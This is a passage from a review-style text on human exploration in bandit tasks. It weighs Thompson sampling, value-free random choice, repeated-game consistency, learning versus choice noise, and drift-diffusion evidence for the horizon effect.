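A risky machine is harder to learn about, and its payoffs also vary more. Someone who enjoys gambling might choose it without caring what she learns, and the variable payoffs might make people's choices erratic for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about its average payoff.

*Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration* (Fan, Gershman and Phelps, 2023) avoided this problem by varying how much the machines' average payoffs drifted. Each machine was either "stable" or "fluctuating", and participants knew which. Both kinds gave noisy payoffs, but a stable machine's average stayed the same during a game while a fluctuating machine's average wandered at random. People are therefore less certain about a fluctuating machine, especially if they haven't tried it for a while.

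Fan and colleagues ran this task in two experiments, with 501 and 484 people. In both, participants favoured the fluctuating machine when the other was stable (p = 0.013 and p = 0.001). In the first experiment, the weight on V/TU was 1.06 (95 per cent interval 0.93 to 1.19), and the hybrid model fit better than models with only one form of exploration. No machine in this task gave the same payoff every time, so a single play never removed all uncertainty. The extreme values of V/TU that complicate the safe-and-risky results therefore can't arise in the same way, which makes the weight on V/TU better evidence here than in the scanner experiment that randomness varies with the degree of uncertainty.

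The direct comparison between kinds of game is less clear. Fan and colleagues report a larger slope with two fluctuating machines than with two stable ones. A larger slope means that choices follow value more closely, but they describe it as more random choice. Either they swapped the labels or the comparison contradicts their conclusion.

### Why Thompson sampling does not predict a horizon effect

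The Thompson formula contains values and uncertainties but not the number of choices left. If a participant sees the same four payoffs in a short and a long game of the Horizon Task, V and TU are the same in both, so Thompson sampling predicts the same chance of choosing the better-looking machine. Standard Thompson sampling alone therefore can't explain why participants' choices were noisier in long games.

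Thompson sampling is also a poor rule for a last choice, when information has no further use. It still acts on random draws, so it sometimes chooses an option with a lower expected reward.

One way to fix the rule is to let people widen or narrow their draws. The model in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* multiplies the spread of each draw by a number γ, which makes the formula Φ(V / (γTU)). In the example with a 4-point lead and an uncertainty of 3 points about each value, a person with γ = 1 takes the better-looking option 83 per cent of the time, and one with γ = 2 takes it 68 per cent. If people raised γ when they had more choices ahead, their choices would depend on both uncertainty and the horizon. This describes the horizon effect, but it doesn't explain why people would change γ or how they would decide how much to change it.

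Uncertainty and the number of choices left are also hard to separate within a single game. In a ten-choice game with risky machines, uncertainty tends to fall as the person learns, while the number of choices left also falls. The hybrid model has no term for choices left, so some of the weight on V/TU could come from people being less careful early in the game. Comparing games with two safe machines to games with two risky ones avoids this problem, because both kinds last ten choices. The difference in slope that Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras found therefore can't be a horizon effect, although it could still come from poorer learning about risky machines.

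### Choices that ignore value

Softmax and Thompson sampling both make bad options unlikely. If an option looks 12 points worse than the alternative and the uncertainty about each is 3 points, a Thompson sampler picks it about 0.2 per cent of the time. People may pick such options more often than that, because the way to explore that takes the least mental effort is to ignore everything one knows and choose at random. Researchers call this value-free random exploration, and it corresponds to the random part of the epsilon-greedy rule. If a person chooses at random on 10 per cent of trials with three options, each option gets at least 3.3 per cent of her choices, however bad it looks.

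Epsilon-greedy alone explained choices poorly in the four-machine experiment by Daw and colleagues. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, tested whether people add some blind choice to a more sophisticated strategy. Their 60 participants picked apples from three trees, with either one or six picks per game. Each game used three of four kinds of tree. Before the first pick, one kind showed three apples and another showed one, and these two kinds were about equally good on average. A third kind also showed one apple but was much worse on average. The fourth was new and showed no apples. The researchers repeated every game once to see whether people would make the same choice again.

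Participants chose the low-value tree more often in long games, where they had six picks, than in short games, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). They also chose trees they knew less about more often in long games, as in other horizon tasks. They earned less on the first pick in long games than in short games, but their average over all six picks was higher.

Before the task, one group took propranolol, which blocks some of the receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical messenger in the brain. Another group took amisulpride, which blocks some dopamine receptors, and a third took a placebo. The propranolol group chose the low-value tree less often than the placebo group (p = 0.005) and chose more consistently when a game was repeated. Amisulpride had no such effect. Dubois and colleagues conclude that noradrenaline controls value-free random exploration.

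Propranolol reduced choices of the low-value tree, but this result does not establish that it reduced exploration in particular. If it had, the reduction should have appeared mainly in long games, where exploring can improve later choices, and not in short games, which allow only one pick. The drug's effect did not differ reliably between short and long games (p = 0.126). With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference, but the results fit equally well with a drug that reduces lapses of attention.

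Value-free choice supplements Thompson sampling in this task. According to *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours*, the model that best predicted held-out choices combined Thompson sampling with a share of value-free choices and a bonus for new trees, which had shown no apples. That bonus is a simpler substitute for UCB, because a person only has to notice that an option is new, not work out how uncertain she is about it.

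Novelty also matters in more complicated tasks. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* fitted four models to two-thirds of its participants and used them to predict the choices of the rest. Three of the models each included a drive to seek novelty, information or surprise, and the fourth included none of these. Novelty seeking was by far the most probable account for most participants, followed by information seeking. A preference for unfamiliar options in a bandit task may therefore be a response to novelty, even when a model with an uncertainty bonus fits it well.

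### Differences between people

If half the participants favour uncertain options and half avoid them, a group analysis may find no effect of uncertainty. In a long bandit task with sudden changes in payoffs, 56 people ranged from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it, and each person's tendency was stable across days of testing. The task included stretches of forced choices so that the better option was not always the more familiar one.

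Those participants also tended to repeat their previous choice, and to stay after a good payoff and switch after a bad one. They relied on these habits more when they were more uncertain. A person who repeats her last choice when she is unsure is following a simple rule, but in a model without a term for repetition, value will predict her choices less well, and her repetition may be mistaken for random exploration. Leaving these habits out of the analysis also made participants look more attracted to uncertainty than they were.

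*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* offers a reason why avoiding uncertainty might sometimes be sensible. Exploring takes time and memory, and a person with little of either may do better to leave the most uncertain options alone. The algorithms in this section account for the reward lost by exploring, but not for the time and memory it takes.

Anxiety may account for a small part of the variation. Fan and colleagues found that people who reported more physical symptoms of anxiety, such as trembling and sweating, gave less weight to relative uncertainty (p = 0.034). Their choices also followed value more closely overall (p < 0.001). In the second experiment, participants predicted each machine's payoffs and rated their confidence, and those with more physical symptoms underestimated how much more uncertain one machine was than the other. A weak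 preference for uncertain options can therefore come from underestimating the uncertainty as well as from disliking it.

### Drifting payoffs and noisy payoffs

UCB and Thompson sampling both respond to how uncertain a person is, regardless of the cause. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, shows that the cause matters. Drift in an option's average payoff and noise in its payoffs both make a person more uncertain. But drift should make exploring the option more valuable, because old information goes out of date, while noise should make it less valuable, because each observation reveals less.

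Suppose a person's uncertainty about an arm's average payoff is 3 points, the average is not drifting, and the payoffs have a variance of 16. One more payoff would typically move her estimate by 1.8 points (the standard deviation of the change) and leave her with an uncertainty of 2.4. If the average also drifts with a variance of 16 before that payoff, the payoff would typically move her estimate by 3.9 points and leave her with an uncertainty of 3.1. If there is no drift but the payoffs have a variance of 64, one more payoff would typically move her estimate by only 1.1 points and leave her with an uncertainty of 2.8. Drift and noisier payoffs both leave her more uncertain than in the first case, and both would make a Thompson sampler choose more randomly, but only drift makes the next payoff more informative.

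Piray proves the general result with the Gittins index, the payment per round at which a person would be just willing to quit the arm permanently. The exploration bonus is the amount by which this index exceeds the arm's estimated value. Extra payoff noise can never raise this bonus. A person who sees less noisy payoffs could add random noise to them and follow any plan available to someone who sees noisier ones, so she can do at least as well. Drift can never lower the bonus, because it widens the range of estimates she might hold after the next payoff. She can keep playing if her estimate rises and quit if it falls, so she gains more from the rises than she loses from the falls.

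The proof concerns the bonus for a single arm, so it is about directed exploration and doesn't show how random a choice should be. It also doesn't give the best policy when unplayed arms drift too, so Piray derived an approximate rule for that case. In simulations, the rule did at least as well as UCB and Thompson sampling.

Piray knows of no experiment that tests whether drift and noise have opposite effects on people's exploration. Fan and colleagues varied only drift, and UCB, Thompson sampling and Piray's analysis all predict that drift increases exploration. The first choice in a safe-and-risky game would be a more useful comparison. Before a participant has tried either machine, she is equally uncertain about both averages, so the hybrid model predicts no preference. By Piray's reasoning, she should lean towards the safe machine, because she can learn from a single payoff what it will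 give for the rest of the game.

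## Is the extra variability random or only unexplained?

The extra noise that the logistic model finds in long games could come from a rule that the model lacks. Suppose that in a [2 2] game the left-hand machine has given 62 and then 46 points, and the right-hand machine 44 and then 48. The left-hand machine is 8 points ahead on average, but a participant who compares only the latest payoff from each machine will pick the right-hand one every time she sees those four payoffs, because 48 beats 46.

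With payoffs as variable as those in the Horizon Task, her rule picks the worse-looking machine in about 16 per cent of games with an 8-point gap, and fitting the logistic model to her choices would give a noise estimate of nearly 5 points. If she averaged the payoffs in short games and used this cruder rule in long ones, her fitted noise would rise with the horizon even though she never chose at random.

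### The same game twice

Wyart (2019) argues in *Leveraging decision consistency to decompose suboptimality in terms of its ultimate predictability* that researchers can separate hidden rules from unpredictable variation by checking whether people make the same choice when a problem is repeated. A rule that depends only on what is on the screen produces the same choice both times, even if the researcher doesn't know the rule.

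According to *Noise in Cognition*, a review by Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), people who choose twice between the same two gambles of similar expected value reverse about a quarter of their choices. Some of these reversals come from a gradual change in taste, since people tend to pick less risky gambles as an experiment goes on. In one analysis that allowed for this change, about one in seven repeated choices still differed.

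Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, applied the method to the Horizon Task. They analysed 65 of the 80 students they recruited, excluding those whose last choices in long games were not clearly better than chance. Including them did not change the main results. Participants played about 154 games on average, including about 65 pairs with identical instructed plays and payoffs. The two games in a pair were several minutes apart, and participants did not know that any game would be repeated.

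Suppose a participant chooses the worse-looking machine with probability p in a certain kind of game, and each choice is an independent draw. She picks that machine both times with probability p², and the better-looking machine both times with probability (1 − p)². Her two choices therefore differ with probability

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

If she chooses the worse-looking machine at random with probability p = 0.3, her choices differ in 42 per cent of pairs of repeated games, whereas they never differ if a fixed rule leads her to that machine in 30 per cent of games. She makes apparent mistakes at the same rate in both cases, so we can distinguish them only by comparing her choices in repeated games.

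The formula needs a separate p for each gap in average payoff and for [1 3] and [2 2] games. Suppose a participant with only random noise has a p of 0.4 in half of her games and 0.1 in the other half. Her choices will differ in 48 per cent of the first set of pairs and 18 per cent of the second, or 33 per cent overall. Putting her average p of 0.25 into the formula would give 37.5 per cent, so she would wrongly appear to follow a rule some of the time. Wang and Wilson made this correction, and simulated players with only random noise then matched the formula.

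Participants fell between the two predictions in both short and long games, and in both [1 3] and [2 2] games. Their choices sometimes differed when a game was repeated (the smallest t(64) against zero was 9.55), but less often than independent draws would (t between 3.12 and 4.83). Participants were also less consistent in long games than in short ones (t = 6.26 in [2 2] games and 5.41 in [1 3] games). A hidden rule about the payoffs on the screen therefore can't fully explain the horizon effect. A participant who switched to a cruder rule in long games would choose the worse-looking machine more often, but she would choose it again when the same game was repeated.

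Dubois and colleagues found no reliable overall difference in consistency between short and long games in their apple-picking task (p = 0.253). This need not contradict Wang and Wilson. Participants chose new trees more often in long games, and a steady preference for new trees makes repeated choices more consistent, which could hide a rise in randomness.

### How much of the noise repeats

To measure the two parts separately, Wang and Wilson split the noise in the logistic model into a deterministic term, which takes the same value in both games of a pair, and a random term, which takes a new value in each game. The model also includes a term for side bias. Without it, a participant's preference for the left-hand machine would be counted as deterministic noise, because the better-looking machine is on the same side in both games.

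The standard deviation of the random term was two to three times that of the deterministic term. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the deterministic term accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variance (95 per cent interval: 5 to 29 per cent).

Both terms grew with the horizon. The random standard deviation rose by 7.1 points and the deterministic one by 2.6, which was about the same increase in proportion to their size in short games. If participants had mainly switched to cruder rules in long games, the deterministic term should have grown faster. Equal proportional growth means that it accounts for about 14 per cent of the increase in variance too. (The same pattern would appear if payoffs simply had less influence on choices in long games, because every other influence would then count for more.)

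The 14 per cent estimate is probably too low. Wang and Wilson simulated participants with known amounts of each kind of noise and fitted the model to their choices. The fit recovered the random standard deviation almost exactly, but the deterministic one came out at 68 per cent of its true size on average. One likely reason is that each pair of games contains two draws of the random term and only one of the deterministic term. Dividing the estimated deterministic standard deviation by 0.68 is a crude correction, but it suggests that the payoffs on the screen may drive about 26 per cent of the variance, with an interval of roughly 10 to 47 per cent.

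As well as chance, the "random" term includes anything that differed between the two games, such as where the participant was looking, whether she was fidgeting and what she remembered of other games. A participant might go by the latest payoffs in game 18 and by the averages when the same game returns as game 100. If her choices then differ, the model counts the difference as random noise, even though she followed a rule both times. The deterministic share is therefore a lower bound, and the remaining 86 per cent is an upper bound on true randomness.

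Wang's interpretation has become more cautious. In a 2020 doctoral dissertation, *An Investigation of Decision Noise and Horizon-Adaptive Exploration in the Explore-Exploit Dilemma*, Wang described the noise behind random exploration as predominantly random. According to the 2026 article, all of the remaining 86 per cent could be deterministic. The experiment supports the later interpretation, because repeating a game keeps the payoffs constant but the participant's state can still change.

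### Neural networks and the horizon gap

Luo and colleagues looked for the missing rules directly, using neural networks, which can learn patterns nobody has specified in advance. Robert Wilson, who led the work introducing the Horizon Task, is an author of both this study and the repeated-games one, so neither is an independent test. The team reasoned that if choices in long games contain hidden structure, the networks should improve predictions more for long games than for short ones, which would shrink the difference in predictability between them.

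Luo and colleagues trained seven kinds of network on the choices of their 1,392 participants. Each network received the four instructed plays with their payoffs, the length of the game and whether it was a [1 3] or a [2 2] game. In the main comparison it also received the participant's identity. They trained the networks on 80 per cent of each person's games and tested them on a held-out 10 per cent.

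The networks fit better than the logistic model as measured by pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that gives the same probability on every trial and 1 for a model that predicts every choice with certainty. The logistic model scored 0.22 and the networks scored between 0.31 and 0.39. These scores mean that the logistic model gave a typical probability of 58 per cent to the choice a participant made, and the best network gave 65 per cent. But in the accuracies that Luo and colleagues report for the first free choice, the difference between short and long games barely changed.

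| Model | Correct in short games | Correct in long games | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, one fit for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 |
| Networks without the participant's identity | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Logistic, fitted to each participant | 79.9% | 73.7% | 6.1 |
| Networks with the participant's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |

The first two rows are almost the same, so any patterns the networks found in the payoffs that hold for people in general added almost nothing to accuracy. Including the participant's identity improved accuracy by about 2 points in both short and long games, so the gap between them stayed at 6 points.

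It is also unclear how much of that improvement reflects hidden rules. A logistic model fitted to one person has only about 49 training games at each horizon, while a network can use what it has learned from other participants to better predict that person's choices. A logistic model that also shared information across participants would be a fairer comparison, and it might reduce the network's advantage.

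Luo and colleagues then repeated the analysis with only each participant's first game. The networks predicted 82.8 per cent of choices in short games and 75.3 per cent in long ones. A gap of 7.5 points in the first game means that boredom or habits built up over dozens of games did not create the difference between short and long games. The logistic model was more accurate than the networks at both horizons, probably because about 1,100 training games are too few for the networks. Its gap was larger, at 11 points, only because its advantage over the networks was greater in short games. Luo and colleagues take the networks' smaller gap as a sign that the networks recovered some structure in long games, but the accuracies don't support that interpretation.

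Repeated games cannot control for the influence of a participant's earlier games, so another version of the networks carried over information from those games. The gap was then 5.4 points (78.4 against 73.0 per cent), and the networks gave little weight to the past. However, the information carried over summarised only the instructed plays, not the participant's free choices, so this version could not have detected a tendency to try the worse-looking machine after playing safe for several games.

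This omission matters because the noise in people's responses can carry over from one response to the next. Sanborn and colleagues review evidence of this in repeated estimates, where the dependence can last over long stretches. If departures from the better-looking machine also come in runs, a participant's recent choices would help predict her next one, and some of what the networks missed would be predictable from data the researchers already had.

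Within long games, accuracy generally rose as the free choices ran out, much as fitted noise had fallen in the 2014 experiment, but in both cases participants had also seen more outcomes by then. Accuracy on the final choice was still lower than in short games, even though exploring could no longer help. One possible reason is that the network predicted each later choice from its own earlier predictions rather than from the participant's actual choices, so it could not track what she had learned from them.

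### From unpredicted to random

Luo and colleagues titled their paper *Random Exploration is Random*, but they concede in the discussion that the remaining gap "does not by itself establish irreducible stochasticity". No network, however flexible, can find the effect of something absent from its data, and these data contain nothing about gaze, small movements, attention, arousal or boredom.

Gaze alone can make choices more predictable. Hayes and Touchard (2026), in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, tracked the eyes of 133 people who were learning which symbols paid best. In the first of their two experiments, models that included how long a person had looked at each symbol predicted choices nearly 6 to 10 per cent more accurately than models without gaze. The difference was clearest when someone looked longer at the worse symbol and then chose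 it. An analyst with only the choices would have attributed many of these mistakes to noise, but most of the gaze models predicted them better than chance, while the models without gaze were well below chance.

That improvement is as large as the gap between short and long games in the Horizon Task. But it comes from a different task, and people may look longer at a symbol because they are already inclined to choose it. In that case, gaze helps to predict the choice without causing it.

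Brain activity before an offer appears can also influence the choice. In *Endogenous fluctuations in the dopaminergic midbrain drive behavioral choice variability*, Chew, Hauser and colleagues (2019) monitored 43 people in a scanner and offered them a choice between a gamble and a sure amount when activity in the midbrain, a region rich in dopamine neurons, was unusually low or high. With offers matched between the two states, people gambled 59.6 per cent of the time after low activity and 56.2 per cent after high activity. The effect is real but small, and knowing the state would hardly help predict a choice, because for the average offer the best guess in either state is that the person will gamble.

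An unmeasured cause can explain the horizon effect only if it varies more in long games or affects choices more strongly there. Tiredness cannot explain it, because it affects both kinds of game alike. Gaze could, if people rely less on payoffs when more choices remain, because where they happened to look would then influence their choices more. Nobody has yet reported whether gaze explains more of people's choices in long games than in short ones. Luo and colleagues propose eye tracking, video and measurements of pupils and heart rate as the next step.

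Even if gaze explained every apparently random choice, it would not explain why the participant looked left this time and right the last time. Her gaze might itself vary at random. Behavioural data can show that variability follows from something measured, but not that it has no cause.

People could learn from this variability even if none of it were truly random. A computer that explores using numbers from a fixed formula learns about its options as well as one that uses a truly random source, as long as the numbers are unrelated to which option is better. The same is true of a person whose choices vary because her eyes wander.

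### What a predictor needs to know

Someone who only wants to predict choices can also set aside whether the variability is truly random and ask how well the available data can predict them. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes the usual benchmark, the noise ceiling, which is an estimate of the best possible prediction given the randomness in people's responses. One way to estimate it is to train a flexible network on a great deal of data. The paper's example is a network trained on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the board game four-in-a-row, which exposed systematic failures in an existing model of how people plan. Such an estimate can be too low, because a better network might predict more accurately.

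A person's inconsistency when a game is repeated limits how well any model can predict her choices from the game alone. Suppose she plays each game twice and chooses differently in 30 per cent of them. Her choices are most predictable if she is equally inconsistent in every game, making her more usual choice 82 per cent of the time, since 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 is about 0.30. Even then, no model that uses only the payoffs could predict more than about 82 per cent of her choices. If her inconsistency is concentrated in a few kinds of game, the limit is lower and can fall to 70 per cent.

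Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*. In their task, people saw up to 16 tilted patterns and judged which deck of cards they came from. About two-thirds of the suboptimality that arose in people's inferences was unsystematic, and the researchers took this as an upper limit on how predictable human choices can be under uncertainty. Such limits apply only to predictions based on the problem alone. Predictions that also use eye tracking or recent choices might exceed them, and in the Horizon Task, adding such data looks more promising than training a bigger network on the same payoffs.

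A predictor who knows only the payoffs should give a probability that depends on how many choices are left. For the earlier participant whose noise doubles from 6 points in short games to 12 in long ones, the probability of choosing an option with an 8-point lead is 79 per cent in short games and 66 per cent in long ones. A predictor who assumes a constant noise of 8 points will say 73 per cent for both, which is too low when one choice remains and too high when six remain.

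## Does the variability arise in learning, in valuing or in choosing?

Suppose the left-hand machine has paid more on average, but a participant chooses the right-hand one. The variability may have arisen in learning, if she misjudged the payoffs as they appeared and now thinks the right-hand machine is better. It may have arisen in valuing, if she judged both machines correctly but gave the payoffs so little weight that something else decided her choice. Or it may have arisen in choosing, if she pressed a button before properly comparing the machines. Each of these flattens the choice curve, and the softmax rule represents all three with one noise parameter.

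The source of the variability affects what a participant's choice means. If she misjudged the payoffs, she chose the machine she believed was better, so she was exploiting based on mistaken estimates rather than exploring.

### Errors in updating values

Learning noise is random error in updating the estimated values. Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023), in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, model it by adding an error to each update:

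new estimate = old estimate + k × (payoff − old estimate) + error

Here k is the fraction by which the learner moves her estimate towards the payoff. The error is a random draw with a standard deviation of ζ times the size of the update, so surprising payoffs cause larger errors.

Suppose her estimate for a machine is 50 points, the machine pays 62, and k is 0.5. Exact learning would bring her estimate to 56. If ζ is also 0.5, the random error in this update has a standard deviation of 3 points, so she could easily end up at 53. The next payoff from that machine would correct only half of this error, leaving her estimate 1.5 points too low, apart from any new error. Learning noise can therefore affect several choices in a row, whereas noise in choosing leaves her estimates unchanged and affects only the current choice. Researchers can use this difference to tell the two apart by fitting a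 model to a long series of choices.

Sanborn and colleagues describe a tilted-pattern experiment by Drugowitsch and colleagues that follows the same logic. Response noise enters once, after the last pattern, whereas noise in the reasoning enters with every pattern and builds up. Noise in the reasoning could explain almost all of people's departures from ideal judgments.

The main evidence for learning noise in bandit tasks comes from two experiments in which a total of 59 people chose between options whose values changed over time. In one condition participants saw only the payoff of the option they chose, and in another they also saw what the other option would have paid. The researchers compared models with and without learning noise, and with and without softmax noise in the choice. When participants saw one payoff, the best model included both. Learning noise accounted for more than half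 of the choices that would count as picking the lower-valued option under a noise-free model.

When participants saw both payoffs, they had no reason to explore, because they would learn the same whichever option they chose. The best model for this condition had learning noise but no choice noise, and the data favoured it over a model with both by a factor of about 10¹⁶. People still sometimes chose the wrong option, but under this model, errors in their estimates could explain this. The size of the errors also correlated with activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and with pupil dilation. This makes it less likely that learning noise is just an artefact of fitting the model.

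These results mean that a model without learning noise will exaggerate how much people explore, not that people fail to explore. Lee and colleagues then asked whether people adjust the two kinds of noise separately. They analysed data from 296 people in two samples. Each person played three versions of a two-armed bandit. In the reference version, the average payoffs stayed fixed during short rounds. In the stochastic version, the averages were also fixed, but individual payoffs varied more around them. In the volatile version, the averages drifted during long rounds.

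In the first sample, choice noise was higher in the volatile version than in the reference and stochastic versions (z = 4.4 for both), while learning noise was lower (z = −2.8 and −4.4, respectively). Both differences appeared again in the second sample. How much a person's learning noise fell was almost uncorrelated with how much their choice noise rose (ρ = −0.03), so the two adjustments seem to be separate.

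Both make sense when payoffs drift. A new payoff may show that a machine has changed, so it is worth learning from precisely, and a machine that has not been chosen for a while may have become the better one, so it is worth checking. In simulations, a given amount of learning noise reduced reward more in the volatile version than in the others, and a given amount of choice noise reduced it less. At the levels Lee and colleagues estimated for their participants, learning noise reduced the potential reward advantage by about 12 per cent, and choice noise by about 4 per cent, in both the stochastic and the volatile versions.

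Learning noise also does little to make people try different options. How often participants switched between machines correlated strongly with their choice noise (ρ = 0.71) but weakly and negatively with their learning noise (ρ = −0.14). Someone who overestimates a machine because of learning noise tends to keep choosing it.

However, some of the rise in choice noise may be the horizon effect seen in the Horizon Task rather than a response to drift. The volatile rounds were also longer, so participants had more choices left in which to use what they learned. The comparison between the reference and stochastic versions avoids this confound. It showed no reliable change in choice noise (p = 0.995), although Thompson sampling predicts more random choices when payoffs vary more widely and leave people less certain.

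It is hard to say how much learning noise contributes to the variability of choices in the Horizon Task. The payoffs stay on the screen, which should limit this noise, but participants know the length of the game from the start and might read the payoffs less carefully in long games. Researchers analyse only the first free choice, so they cannot check whether a mistake persisted in later choices.

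### How evidence builds up to a choice

Response times provide another way to separate the sources of variability. The drift-diffusion model describes a decision as a running total of evidence that starts midway between two thresholds, one for each machine. A steady push, called the signal, moves the total towards the machine that has paid more, while random jolts, called the noise, move it in either direction. The participant chooses the machine whose threshold the total reaches first.

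If one machine is far ahead, the push is strong and the total usually reaches the correct threshold quickly. If the machines are close, the random jolts have more influence and the decision takes longer. Low thresholds make decisions faster, but a few jolts can then carry the total to the wrong one.

Let ΔR be the left-hand machine's lead in average payoff, g the strength of the push per point of lead, θ the distance from the starting point to each threshold, and c the standard deviation of the noise that builds up in one second. The probability of choosing the left-hand machine is

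P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2gθΔR / c²))

This is the softmax rule with a noise parameter of c² / (2gθ). A choice curve can therefore become flatter because the signal (g) is weaker, the noise (c) is greater or the threshold (θ) is lower. Choice data alone determine only the ratio, so they cannot distinguish between these causes.

The average decision time depends on the same quantities in a different way:

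decision time = θ / (gΔR) × tanh(gθΔR / c²)

The function tanh roughly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. The full response time also includes a constant for seeing the screen and pressing a key. The table applies both formulas to a machine that is 8 points ahead. The baseline has g = 1/12, θ = 1 and c = 1, which gives the noise parameter of 6 points from the earlier example.

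| Change from baseline | Chooses the better-looking machine | Average decision time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79% | 0.87 s |
| Signal halved | 66% | 0.96 s |
| Threshold halved | 66% | 0.24 s |
| Noise and threshold both doubled | 66% | 0.96 s |

Halving the signal has the same effect on choices as halving the threshold, but response times can distinguish the two because a weaker signal slows decisions and a lower threshold speeds them up. Response times can't distinguish halving the signal from doubling both the noise and the threshold, since the choices and times are the same in either case. Researchers therefore usually set the noise to 1 and measure the signal and threshold relative to it, so the fitted signal strength is a signal-to-noise ratio.

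### Why weaker reward looks like more noise

The same ambiguity exists in the simpler model of choice, as Wang and Wilson show in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*. Suppose a participant multiplies the difference in reward by a weight w before she adds the other influences. She chooses the left-hand machine when

wΔR + AΔI + B + noise > 0

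where AΔI is the information bonus and B the side preference, as before. Dividing everything by w can't change which side of zero the total falls on, so she makes exactly the same choices when

ΔR + AΔI/w + B/w + noise/w > 0

If w is one half, her choices look like those of someone who gives reward its full weight but has twice the noise. Her information bonus and side preference, measured in points, also appear to double. A participant whose bonus is 4 points in short games would appear to have a bonus of 8 in long games, even if her interest in information hadn't changed. Some of the rise in the bonus that researchers attribute to directed exploration could therefore come from a weaker response to reward.

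The drift-diffusion fits in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* suggest that reduced attention to reward doesn't fully explain the bonus. The fits estimate the effects of information and reward separately, and the effect of information was stronger in long games (t(45) = 6.55). It would have stayed the same if participants had only attended less to reward.

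### Signal and threshold in the Horizon Task

Feng and colleagues fitted the model to participants' first free choices and response times. People took longer when the two machines had paid similar amounts, as the model predicts. For most differences in payoff, they were also slower in long games than in short ones, which is expected if the signal is weaker but not if the threshold is lower.

In the full fit, the signal-to-noise ratio for reward in long games was about 0.645 times its value in short games (t(45) = 6.65), and the threshold was about 0.933 times its short-game value (t(45) = 3.55). The noise parameter is inversely proportional to both, so the lower signal-to-noise ratio alone would raise it by 55 per cent, and the lower threshold alone by 7 per cent. Most of the increase in the noise parameter therefore comes from the signal-to-noise ratio.

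Together the two changes would raise noise by about 66 per cent, but in the logistic model it more than doubled. The ratios summarise different participants, so they needn't multiply exactly. The fit also showed that payoffs shifted the starting point of the running total less in long games, which would make choices follow value less closely.

Feng and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the signal weakened or the noise grew. However, their results are evidence against the idea that only the noise grew. The fit measures both signal and threshold relative to the noise, so an increase in noise alone would have reduced both by the same proportion, but the signal-to-noise ratio fell much further than the threshold. Growing noise could explain this only if participants also raised their thresholds almost enough to compensate, whereas a weaker signal would explain it without that coincidence.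 Wang and Wilson favour a weaker signal because the repeatable and random parts of the noise grew in proportion, but by their own algebra this would also happen if something amplified all the noise.

Brain measurements could help show whether the signal weakens or the noise grows in long games. A weaker signal should reduce the brain's average response to reward, while more noise should leave the average unchanged but make the response more variable. Luo and colleagues cite work on monkeys in which prefrontal activity was more variable during random exploration and carried weaker signals about the choice, so both signal and noise may change.

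A lower signal-to-noise ratio does not have to arise during the decision either. If a participant has misjudged a machine's payoffs, her evidence favors the wrong choice for as long as she thinks about it. The model of Feng and colleagues calculates the evidence from the payoffs on the screen and has no term for such mistakes, so they may appear in its fit as weak or noisy reward signals. The model separates the threshold from everything that affects the quality of the evidence, including learning.

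### Older adults

The threshold makes little difference in younger adults but matters more when comparing age groups. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues, 2025) fitted a similar model to 157 people aged 65 to 74 and 141 aged 18 to 30. The two groups were equally noisy in short games. Both were noisier in long games, but the increase was smaller in the older group, which therefore showed less random exploration. The older group's information bonus was smaller in both kinds of game but still rose with the horizon.

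Younger and older adults were equally noisy in short games because two differences cancelled out. Older adults had a lower signal-to-noise ratio for reward and a higher threshold, so their evidence was poorer but they collected more of it before choosing. They also responded more slowly. In long games, only the younger group lowered their threshold. The signal-to-noise ratio fell in both groups, but it fell less in the older group, so the two groups ended up at similar levels.

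To measure the threshold's effect, Phelps and colleagues calculated how noisy older adults' choices would be if they kept their own signal-to-noise ratio but had the younger group's average threshold. Their choice noise would be 18.5 per cent higher in short games and 29.4 per cent higher in long ones, an effect that can't be seen from their choices alone.

Phelps and colleagues attribute reduced random exploration in old age mainly to a higher threshold. This explains why older adults are not noisier, but a threshold raised by the same proportion in short and long games would reduce noise by the same proportion in both, leaving the proportional rise from short to long games unchanged. The smaller rise in older adults must come from smaller changes in their threshold and signal when the game is longer, which the paper also reports.

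The researchers suggest that older adults' high threshold may be a healthy way to make up for poor evidence. Older adults chose the better machine more often than younger ones on the first two free choices of long games. But if each person were compensating for poor evidence, one might expect people with a lower signal-to-noise ratio to have a higher threshold, and they did not reliably have one. Older adults may instead prefer accuracy to speed.

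### Exploring or saving effort?

A weaker response to reward is compatible with exploration, since it makes people try the worse-looking machine more often. We would also expect it if they were just taking less care. Comparing two sets of payoffs takes attention, and participants may attend less when they can correct a bad first choice. In that case, they might still learn something from the worse-looking machine, but they would not have chosen it for that purpose.

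The accumulator in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* shows how such a strategy could work. It multiplies each machine's total reward by a constant, and a larger constant makes choices more consistent but carries a larger penalty. Because the program adds rewards instead of averaging them, the totals grow during the game. If one machine gives 10 points more each time, the totals differ by 20 after two plays of each and by 40 after four. As this gap grows, choices become more consistent without a larger constant, so a program for long games can use a small one, though it will make more mistakes at the start. This reproduces both the extra noise at the start of long games and its decline as the game goes on.

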